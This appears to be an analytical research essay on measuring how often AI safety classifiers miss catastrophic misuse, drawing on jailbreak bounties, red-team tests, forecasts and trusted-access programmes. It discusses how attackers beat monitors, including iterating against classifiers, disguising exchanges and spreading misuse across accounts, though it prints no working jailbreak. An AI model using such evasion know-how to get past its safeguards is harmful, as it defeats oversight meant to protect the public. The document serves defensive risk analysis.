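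The number of universal jailbreaks found in the production system may not be zero, depending on the definition. Another footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it would arguably count under that definition.

### Why a discovery rate is not a miss rate

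The discovery rate divides the number of methods found by the number of queries, so it doesn't measure the miss rate, which is the share of all misuse that the classifier misses. A query that contributed to no high-risk vulnerability may still have gone unblocked. For example, an attack that got five full answers out of the model would not count as a discovery. In the 2025 demonstration, 339 people got past the first question, but only four got past the eighth.

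The success rate also depends on who is counted. The demonstration drew 13,960 participants, but Anthropic's figure of 339 includes only those who passed at least one question. The four who finished are 1.2% of the 339 and 0.03% of all participants. For the later bounties, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else.

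The attempts are also not independent. Participants made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. Many of these must have been small variations on one idea, or the output of a script. If every participant tried twice as many variations of the same failing ideas, the discovery rate per attempt would halve, even though the system would be no harder to break.

Reuse matters most for the risk, but the discovery rate counts a method only once, however many people later use it. Suppose 100 people want to misuse the model and each spends 17 hours looking for a way past the classifier. At the bounty's rate of one discovery per 1,736 hours, we would expect about one of them to succeed. With that same discovery rate, 1% of the group gets through if that person keeps the method secret, and 100% gets through if that person posts it online and Anthropic doesn't notice.

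In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions and don't degrade the answers. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks (2026) includes four factors that a count of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts leaves out: how many tasks a jailbreak works on, how easily an attacker could obtain it, how much it adds to the attacker's abilities, and how much effort it takes to use.

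Discovery rates are also hard to compare between rounds because Anthropic changed the setup. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the two intermediate ones guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue, at least for the first of these changes, that the guarded model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. For the last two rounds, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones for practice, which should have made discoveries easier. It paid more for universal methods and less for partial ones, so people who could answer only six questions had less reason to report it. It also stopped deducting queries from a limited credit, which probably encouraged more attempts and so lowered the discovery rate per attempt. The last two rounds are therefore the most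 alike, and comparing only those, five in 569,000 against one in 198,000, gives a $p$ of about 0.5.

Some features of these tests make Anthropic's systems look weaker than they would be in practice. Participants in the 2025 demonstration got an automatic grade for each answer, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, though in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. The answers that get through may also be poor. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. These points reduce an attacker's chance of success after a miss, which is a separate factor in the residual risk, but they don't make the discovery rate a measure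 of the miss rate.

### Miss rates on stored attacks

Measuring a miss rate requires running the classifier on every attack in a fixed set. In the early 2025 test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by machine. They succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the first classifiers in place. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone, which gives an LR− of about 0.05.

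In the newer work, Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges by human red-teamers, none of whose exchanges had been used in training. The best probe reads the activations from every layer of the model. It let through about 1.4% of the exchanges at a threshold that refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that miss rate, a pass divides the odds of misuse by about 70. If the model produced nothing harmful in some of the 7,000 exchanges, the miss rate among the harmful ones is higher than 1.4%.

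The best available estimate of the miss rate, about 100 in 7,000, is fairly precise. If the exchanges were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1% to 1.7%, but it should be wider because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. The larger problem is that the estimate covers only existing attacks, written by people who were not trying to beat this probe. Someone who can query the finished system will drop what fails and keep what works, and the stored collection can't show how often they would then succeed. The bounty does test this, but it yields a single event and no miss rate, so it is only weak evidence that new attacks are hard to find.

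Neither test provides data on real attackers. In 2025 Anthropic described using slower, more accurate classifiers on stored traffic, which could find jailbreaks already in use and might show how often people discover them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had given this work less emphasis because the results were not "actionable enough". The results would have been valuable for estimating the miss rate, though they may well have been of little use for blocking attacks.

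### Two classifiers that make different mistakes

The two checks in OpenAI's monitor missed many of the same cases. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a similar overlap by having each classifier score the stored attacks and comparing the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two classifiers rank everything in the same order and near 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was lower between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers.

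Averaging the scores of two separate classifiers let through slightly fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the probe with one separate classifier helped much more, even though the probe takes far less compute to run. This is probably because the separate classifiers are both language models reading the same text, whereas the probe reads what happens inside Claude. The researchers tuned the weights of each average on the same attacks they used to score it, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well for the average that included the probe.

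A lower correlation doesn't make the two classifiers independent, so one can't multiply their miss rates to find how often both miss an attack. Anthropic trained the probe to reproduce the scores of another Constitutional Classifier, so it may miss the same attacks as that classifier. The correlation also measures how similarly the two classifiers rank all the stored attacks, while the miss rate depends only on the few that score lowest. Two classifiers could rank most attacks differently and still both give a low score to the same new one.

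As with OpenAI's two stages, the system also misses any misuse that the first stage fails to escalate. Anthropic limits these misses by setting a loose threshold for the probe, which escalates about 110 exchanges for each one the system finally flags.

### Traffic that no classifier checked

All these rates describe classifiers that are running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. This gap existed throughout the month when Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate, and participants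 in the bounties could not have found it by attacking the classifiers.

LR− was 1 for that traffic, and the miss rate of the whole service can't be lower than the share of misuse that goes through such gaps. In an invented example, if 2% of all attempted misuse went through unchecked channels and the classifiers missed 1.4% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be about 3.4%, and even a perfect classifier would only reduce it to 2%.

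Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 could detect misuse, since its search could also have missed some. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind it doesn't know about.

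## How many people attempt catastrophic misuse: flagged traffic, past attacks and expert forecasts

Estimating residual risk requires multiplying the classifier's miss rate by the number of attempts, which depends on what counts as an attempt. Many people ask a chatbot suspicious questions out of curiosity, for a novel or to see how it responds. Far fewer make a serious attempt, spending weeks or months trying to obtain a weapon. Successful attacks are rarer still, and there is no public record of a terrorist starting an epidemic.

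The residual-risk formula multiplies the number of serious attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Police files, court records and news reports provide evidence about serious attempts. A developer's own traffic provides evidence mostly about suspicious questions, and expert forecasts are usually about successful attacks.

### From the flag rate to the rate of misuse

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic reported a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic, or 500 flags per million exchanges. Some flags may be real misuse and others false alarms, and the classifier will also have missed some misuse. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts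 by splitting the flags into true and false ones:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})$$

Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

With a flag rate of 0.05% and an assumed sensitivity of 0.9, the answer depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate (own arithmetic):

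| False-positive rate | False alarms per million harmless exchanges | Estimated misuse per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 556 |
| 0.04% | 400 | 111 |
| 0.049% | 490 | 11 |
| 0.0499% | 499 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 0 |
| 0.051% | 510 | −11 |

Nine extra false alarms per million would cut the estimate from 11 to 1, and another eleven would make it negative. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 antibody surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticize the estimator for often giving negative prevalences and for treating the test's accuracy as known when researchers have to estimate that too. A false-positive rate from a different set of conversations can be badly wrong. For example, Anthropic tuned some earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and using that rate here would give an estimate of minus 556 misuses per million.

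How many exchanges would it take to measure the false-positive rate well enough? Write $f$ for the flag rate in $n$ exchanges, $s$ for the sensitivity measured on $m$ known cases of misuse, $c$ for the specificity measured on $r$ exchanges known to be harmless, and $\hat\rho$ for the estimated prevalence. The variance that Edwards and colleagues give is then

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{s(1-s)\,\hat\rho^2}{m} + \frac{c(1-c)(1-\hat\rho)^2}{r}\right]$$

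The first term is small for a large service because $n$ is huge. The second is close to zero when misuse is rare, since it contains the square of the prevalence. The third doesn't shrink with the prevalence. With a million exchanges known to be harmless, the third term alone gives a standard error of about 25 misuses per million, more than twice the estimate of 11. Reducing the standard error to 1 per million would take about 600 million such exchanges.

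Someone would also have to know that those exchanges were harmless. If a developer took a sample of ordinary traffic and assumed it was harmless, the sample would contain misuse at the usual rate. Apart from chance variation, the measured false-positive rate would then equal the flag rate, and the estimated prevalence would be zero however much misuse there was.

The estimator can be very imprecise even for a common condition. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's specificity was estimated from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

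A developer can avoid having to estimate and subtract the false positives by having people read the flags. If reviewers read all 500 flags per million and confirm ten, the estimate is 10/0.9, or about 11 misuses per million. Reviewers also make mistakes, and wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add about five cases to the ten. But this is a far smaller problem than measuring a false-positive rate to within one in a million.

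Sensitivity then becomes the main uncertainty. Ten confirmed cases per million imply 11 actual misuses per million if the screen catches 90% of misuse, 20 if it catches half, and 100 if it catches a tenth. An estimate like 90% would have to come from a test set, which may not resemble real attacks. To check it on real traffic, someone has to review what the screen passed.

### Auditing the traffic that passed

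Reviewers can read a random sample of passed exchanges and count the misuse they find. If they find none among $n$, the rule of three used earlier for Anthropic's bounty results puts the upper 95% limit on the false omission rate at about $3/n$. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would have to read 3 million exchanges, which at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. In the earlier invented service, where one passed account in 10 million belonged to a misuser, they would have to review nearly every account.

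This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every case of misuse they read. If they recognise only half, they must read 6 million exchanges to establish the same limit. Reviewers may also miss an exchange that the classifier missed because it looked like ordinary laboratory work, and a plot spread over fifty conversations may contain no exchange that looks alarming on its own.

Claude Sonnet 5 searched Anthropic's 133 million unchecked contractor exchanges, far more than people could read, and found no clearly concerning case. If it could recognise all misuse, this result would put the upper limit on the misuse rate at about 1 in 44 million exchanges. If it could recognise only half, the limit would be about 1 in 22 million. The search sets no limit on misuse disguised in a way the model never recognises. Contractors may also differ from the public.

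Auditors can save much of the effort by sampling more heavily from exchanges that score just below the classifier's threshold, which are more likely to be misuse than those near zero. Suppose a classifier passes 100 million exchanges, including 100 misuses, and 90 of those misuses are in the 1% of exchanges with the highest scores. Reading 50,000 exchanges at random would turn up 0.05 misuses on average, so the auditors would almost certainly find nothing. Reading 50,000 from the top 1% would turn up 4.5 on average. Because the auditors would be reading one in 20 exchanges from that group, they would multiply the number of misuses found by 20, giving an average estimate of 90 for the group.

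The other 99 million exchanges contain ten misuses, about one in 10 million. Suppose the auditors also read 10,000 of these and find no misuse. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 could still be misuse, or about 30,000 exchanges. The auditors have measured the top group quite well, but their upper limit for the whole service is still around 30,000, although the true number is 100. If one of the 10,000 had happened to be misuse, the auditors would have estimated 9,900 cases among the 99 million.

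Sampling by score is a good way to find near misses and to decide whether the threshold is too high, but it provides little evidence about attackers who have beaten the classifier outright. A good jailbreak makes a dangerous exchange look harmless to the classifier, so the exchange will probably fall in the low-scoring group.

### Cases that somebody noticed

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the question of how likely people are to misuse an AI system into three stages. *Plausibility* is whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, *performance* is how well it does it, and *observed use* is whether people actually use it that way. In a 2023 exercise, for example, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. This was evidence of plausibility but little evidence of performance, because the exercise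 didn't compare the chatbots with a search engine.

Only observed use is direct evidence of the base rate, and it can differ from what the first two stages suggest. Goldstein and Sastry give a hypothetical example in which researchers worry that terrorists will use a language model to design a new chemical, but the terrorists instead use it to plan the timing and location of an attack. A screen designed to detect chemistry would not count those terrorists.

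Observed cases give a lower bound on the number of attempts, because some attempts may go undetected. The undetected number may well be large, since people who plan attacks try to hide. Goldstein and Sastry add that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, and that no third party yet verifies whether AI companies catch particular kinds of misuse. A count made while a screen is running also leaves out people the safeguards deterred from trying. But the lower bound holds only if every counted case is an attempt of the kind in question.

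For attacks without AI, the largest public record is the one that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents. START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* describes 593 events involving violent non-state actors from 1990 to 2024, about 17 a year. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, counts 581 attempts in this database to obtain a weapon:

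| | Attempts to obtain a weapon | Weapon obtained |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 581 | 263 (45%) |
| Individuals acting alone | 82 | 21 (26%) |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 (20%) |
| Individuals acting alone, biological agents | 48 | 10 (21%) |

Success here means obtaining the weapon, whether or not it kills anyone. Few of the people known to have pursued biological weapons wanted to commit mass murder, and those few concentrated on agents that don't cause epidemics. Righetti cites a colleague's count of about two science or engineering graduates in 30 years who might have switched to an epidemic agent if they could.

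The database also misses cases. It covers ideologically motivated events, while START's *Foundational Datasets* describes a separate prototype database for criminal ones, so someone with a purely personal grudge may not appear in the main count. Police may keep a foiled plot quiet, and US local police have no general duty to report one. Righetti found about eight public ricin cases in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, which is over 30 times the public figure. Attack rates can also change quickly, as when jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

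Missing cases distort a risk estimate less when the number of attempts and the chance of success come from the same record, because failures are easier to overlook than successes. If there were really 480 lone biological attempts instead of 48, but still only ten successes, the chance of success would be 2% instead of 21%, and multiplying it by the number of attempts would still give ten. Combining an expert's estimate that includes the hidden attempts with a chance of success from a database that omits them would, in this example, overstate the number of successes tenfold.

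AI companies have begun to publish their own cases. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported on malicious activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the 154-page report includes five biological case studies, all involving researchers who used Claude for advanced work with possible weapons applications. Anthropic banned the accounts.

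We can't infer the rate of serious attempts from five cases in nine months. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users got round regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, which is a good reason to think that others did the same unnoticed. But a researcher in a blocked country may have reason to hide even vaccine work, so the five cases are a lower bound on suspicious research but may not be one on attempts to build a weapon. The cases are also a selection. Anthropic, quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

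Cyber misuse is easier to count. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones it had enough detail about. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, so a better classifier or more investigators would have produced a higher count from the same users.

When classifiers and investigators both look for misusers, we can estimate how many both miss from the overlap between their lists. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifiers find 80 accounts, investigators find 50, and 40 accounts are on both lists. The classifiers found 40 of the investigators' 50, or 80%. If they also find 80% of all misusers, there are 100 in total, and ten are on neither list. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but careless people will tend to end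 up on both and careful ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low.

### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) presents the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject up to that time. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions. The median expert's answers were:

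| Condition | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.3% forecast includes whatever help from AI the experts expected by 2028, so it isn't quite a forecast for a world without AI. They probably didn't expect much help, because most of them thought the capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025.

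In the influenza scenario, safeguards lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase over 0.3%. The experts judged the safeguards as a package, which included protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, so the reduction can't be attributed to classifiers alone.

The forecasters also disagreed widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reported a follow-up survey of 77 people, whose median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. The question also covered outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage, and "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, which screening for malicious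 users would not prevent.

The follow-up compared the forecasters' predictions with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, some of them without biosecurity safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%.

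Of the 65 people who answered again after hearing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The experts in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and the forecasters in the second overestimated how much it would help novices with lab work. These errors push the forecast risk in opposite directions, so we can't tell from them whether 0.3% is too high or too low. By the rule of three, fifty years without a deliberate epidemic rule out only annual risks above about 6%, which is consistent with nearly every forecast in the survey.

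### Working back to the number of attempts

These forecasts cover successful attacks and accidents, so they can't be used as the number of attempts in the residual-risk formula. Multiplying 0.3% by a chance of success would count the difficulty of making a weapon twice. Estimating the number of attempts requires removing the accidents and then dividing by the chance of success. If, for illustration, half of the 0.3% is deliberate and one serious attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there are 1.5 attempts a year. If one in 100 succeeds, there is about one attempt every seven years.

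Righetti works in the other direction, starting with the number of people who might try. He considers only individuals or very small groups who want to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, and he counts someone as trying after at least a month of effort. To estimate how many do so, he compares several kinds of evidence. The table applies his rates to the roughly 20 million people worldwide who have a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree and could afford the equipment (the last column is own arithmetic):

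| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | Attempts a year among 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Known CBRN cases | about 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 | 2 |
| Spread of extreme beliefs and how often believers turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01 | 0.0004 to 0.2 |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 0.01 to 100 | 0.2 to 2,000 |

Righetti treats the estimate from beliefs as a lower bound and the survey as an upper bound, and suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question. He settles on about 0.03 per million for these graduates, 0.3 for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and 0.01 for everyone else with enough money. All three rates are below one per million, so the invented service with one misuser per million accounts was pessimistic by his standards. Together they imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide.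 Most attempts fail in the laboratory or before release, and Righetti gives a successful release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths. He puts the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%), or about one epidemic for every 1,700 serious attempts.

Righetti's 0.15% is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%, but this is weak confirmation because the two figures cover different events and he used answers from the institute's survey to set some of his inputs.

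On Righetti's figures, flagged traffic would also be a misleading guide to the number of attempts. A hypothetical service with a billion exchanges a month and 11 misuses per million would handle 132,000 misuses a year. If all 2.6 serious attempts in the world took place on that service, and each involved 1,000 dangerous exchanges, they would account for 2% of that total. On his central values, people with a doctorate in laboratory biology make fewer than 2% of the serious attempts but account for about 70% of the risk before any help from AI.

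## Novices, experts and vetted users behind one screen

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes two ways its models could contribute to a biological attack. They could help novices obtain or make a known biological threat and release it, or they could help experts, who may also modify the agent. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to helping novices. Specialists it consulted raised the risk of helping experts, and OpenAI decided to guard against that as well.

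The same classifiers screen novices and experts, and OpenAI has since added a third group, vetted customers who face fewer restrictions. If the classifiers miss misuse more often in the more dangerous groups, a risk estimate based on average recall can be far too low.

### The pooled miss rate and the harm-weighted one

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt grave misuse, nine of them novices and one an expert. The screen stops 98% of novices' attempts but only 30% of experts'. A novice who gets through has a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack, and an expert who gets through has a 5% chance.

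| | Nine novices | One expert | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to pass the screen | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Share of those who pass | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Successful attacks a year without the screen | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| Successful attacks a year with the screen | 0.0002 | 0.0350 | 0.0352 |

The screen reduces expected successful attacks by only 40%, even though its pooled miss rate is just 8.8%, because it mostly stops people who would have failed anyway.

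A *harm-weighted miss rate* corrects for this by counting each group according to the damage it would do. Write $n_i$ for the number of attempts by group $i$, $m_i$ for the group's miss rate, and $h_i$ for the harm to expect from one of its attempts if nothing stops it (the chance of success times the damage). Then

$$\text{harm-weighted miss rate} = \frac{\sum_i n_i h_i m_i}{\sum_i n_i h_i}$$

In the example it is 60%. It equals the pooled rate if every group has the same $h_i$ or the same $m_i$.

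The choice of rate affects which improvements look worthwhile. Making the screen perfect against novices would cut the pooled miss rate from 8.8% to 7.0% and expected attacks by half a percent. Raising the sensitivity for experts from 0.30 to 0.50 instead would cut the pooled rate by about the same amount, to 6.8%, but would cut expected attacks by 28%.

The 60% includes attacks that the expert could have managed without an AI system. If the expert would have had a 4% chance of success without the system, it adds only one percentage point. The miss rate is 38% if users are weighted by how much the system raises their chance of success, assuming that novices could not succeed alone. Experts account for most of the risk from an AI system only if it helps them substantially.

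The split is more extreme in Righetti's estimates, where people with a doctorate in laboratory biology make very few of the attempts but account for most of the risk. With his figures and the sensitivities from the example, the pooled miss rate would be about 3.4% and the harm-weighted miss rate about 50%.

The sensitivities of 0.98 and 0.30 are invented, and OpenAI's tests only partly show the real gap. Without the monitor, GPT-5's main reasoning model answered unsafely on 7.9% of difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates, less than twice the 4.3% rate on risky prompts resembling ordinary traffic. OpenAI also reviewed 60 jailbreaks that people found through Gray Swan, which hosts an online arena for red teamers. The monitor would have blocked 58 of them, and the other two were grading errors.

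The monitor missed none of the 58 examples, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%. But OpenAI had picked ten examples from each of six types of jailbreak. If the monitor treats all examples of a type alike, there were only six independent tests, and the upper limit is 39%. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was patching it, and argued that anyone developing it on the real service would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. The miss rate for skilled attackers therefore depends partly on whether they can finish developing a method before OpenAI bans them.

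To test how much ChatGPT agent helps novices, OpenAI gave contractors with a technical background outside biology hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous agents. The average score was 44.7% without the AI system and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without and 36.9% with on the other. OpenAI concluded that the system had no large effect. A moderate effect remains possible, since the 95% interval for the difference on the first quiz runs from about −3 to 15 percentage points (own arithmetic). The quizzes also don't measure how much the system would help an expert, whose questions would be different.

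### Ten passes from one account

Ten passes from the same account may lower the odds of misuse only slightly more than one pass does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that harmless users always pass, and that the screen catches half of all misusers 90% of the time but never catches the other half, whose disguise always works. The average miss rate is then 0.55, which is also the likelihood ratio for one pass. The ratio for ten passes is about 0.5, because the disguised misusers pass every time. Multiplying 0.55 by itself ten times would give 0.0025, but that wrongly assumes that each pass is independent of the others.

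| Passes in a row | LR− by multiplication | True LR− | Factor contributed by the latest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.505 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.5005 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Out of 100 misusers, 55 pass the first check, and 50 of those have a disguise that the screen can't detect. The second check can only catch people among the other five. After that, nearly every misuser left has the disguise, so passing further checks is almost no additional evidence that a user is harmless.

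If each person has a fixed miss rate $m$ and that person's checks are independent, the chance that a random misuser passes $k$ checks is the average of $m^k$. Raising the average miss rate to the power $k$ instead gives a smaller number whenever people's miss rates differ. With a prior of one in a million, a developer who made this mistake would put the chance of misuse after ten passes at about 1 in 400 million, when it is really 1 in 2 million.

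The example also assumes that a misuser asks something dangerous every time. Real misusers presumably also use their accounts for emails and homework. If one in 100 of their exchanges is dangerous and the classifier catches 90% of those, a single passed exchange has a likelihood ratio of 0.991. Someone who has not yet started on a plot will have a clean record however good the classifier is.

An account's history may also mix several people or show only part of what one person did. OpenAI's list of ways to exploit ChatGPT agent includes spreading misuse over several accounts and returning after a ban, and the company says it takes measures against both. In the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, one developer's account can carry requests from thousands of end users. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each end user, so that a flag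 can lead to a ban for one person. If a developer uses the identifier to investigate suspicious requests, OpenAI can count passes and flags per person, but the same person may still reach the model through another company's product.

### How knowing the user changes the estimate

Information about a user changes the prior odds of misuse, and it may also change the screen's miss rate and specificity. On Righetti's rates, a virologist is 30 times as likely to make a serious attempt as someone with no scientific training. Suppose the screen misses 70% of virologists who attempt misuse, because they can phrase their questions as normal research, and wrongly flags 10% of harmless virologists. For untrained people, suppose it misses 2% and wrongly flags 0.1%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 for the virologist and 0.02 for the untrained person. After both pass, the virologist is nearly 1,200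 times as likely as the untrained person to be a misuser.

Both probabilities are tiny, at about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 5 billion, but a developer who adjusted only the prior would underestimate the difference between them by a factor of about 39. The miss rate can change again if the classifier receives information about the user. A classifier that adjusts for how often virologists ask alarming questions will flag fewer of their harmless questions and probably miss more of their dangerous ones.

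### Trusted access for biology and cybersecurity

Trusted-access programmes use this kind of information to give vetted users fewer restrictions, mainly because safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons. Only organisations can use the form for the current programme, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must also confirm that they have a way to report misconduct, controls against insider threats such as periodic access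 reviews, and a named person who monitors those threats. They must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the company began sponsoring access for vetted developers of biodefence tools in May 2026.

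The cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has published numbers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards from general models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI measured how often each setup completes advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or building a chain of exploits:

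| Setup | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers barely changes the completion rate on these requests, because the model still refuses nearly all of them. OpenAI had to train a different model to reach a 95% completion rate. A professional tester might legitimately make these requests, so the completion rates are not miss rates. But a misuser who gets into a Red account can expect about 63 times as many answers to such requests as on an ordinary account. If each answer given to a misuser is equally dangerous, vetting has to make misusers about 63 times rarer in that tier just to keep the risk per account the same.

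That may be harder than it sounds, because misusers have a special reason to apply. Suppose one person in a million is a misuser, misusers are 100 times as likely as others to apply, and vetting rejects 95% of misusers and 5% of everyone else. Then one applicant in 10,000 is a misuser, as is about one approved user in 190,000. With these invented numbers, approved users are about five times as likely as the general public to be misusers, even though the vetting works well.

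OpenAI's later Daybreak rules are more cautious with newer models. Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on Astra require Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, released to some Red customers in November 2026, requires a separate approval. Some security researchers object that the limits on Blue users put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly available models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

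### When somebody else uses the vetted account

Vetting describes the person who applied, and a thief can use the account without passing any of the checks. Write $\theta$ for the chance that a given account falls into a thief's hands during the year. The chance that a misuser controls it is then

$$P(M) = (1-\theta)\,P(M \mid \text{owner}) + \theta\,P(M \mid \text{thief})$$

Even perfect vetting, which would exclude every misuser who applied, wouldn't stop thieves from taking over vetted accounts. If they take over one account in 1,000 each year and one thief in ten plans grave misuse, the base rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million assumed for ordinary accounts. With 5,000 vetted accounts and almost no restrictions, an average of half a misuser a year would get through, compared with one expected to pass the ordinary screen in the earlier example of ten million accounts.

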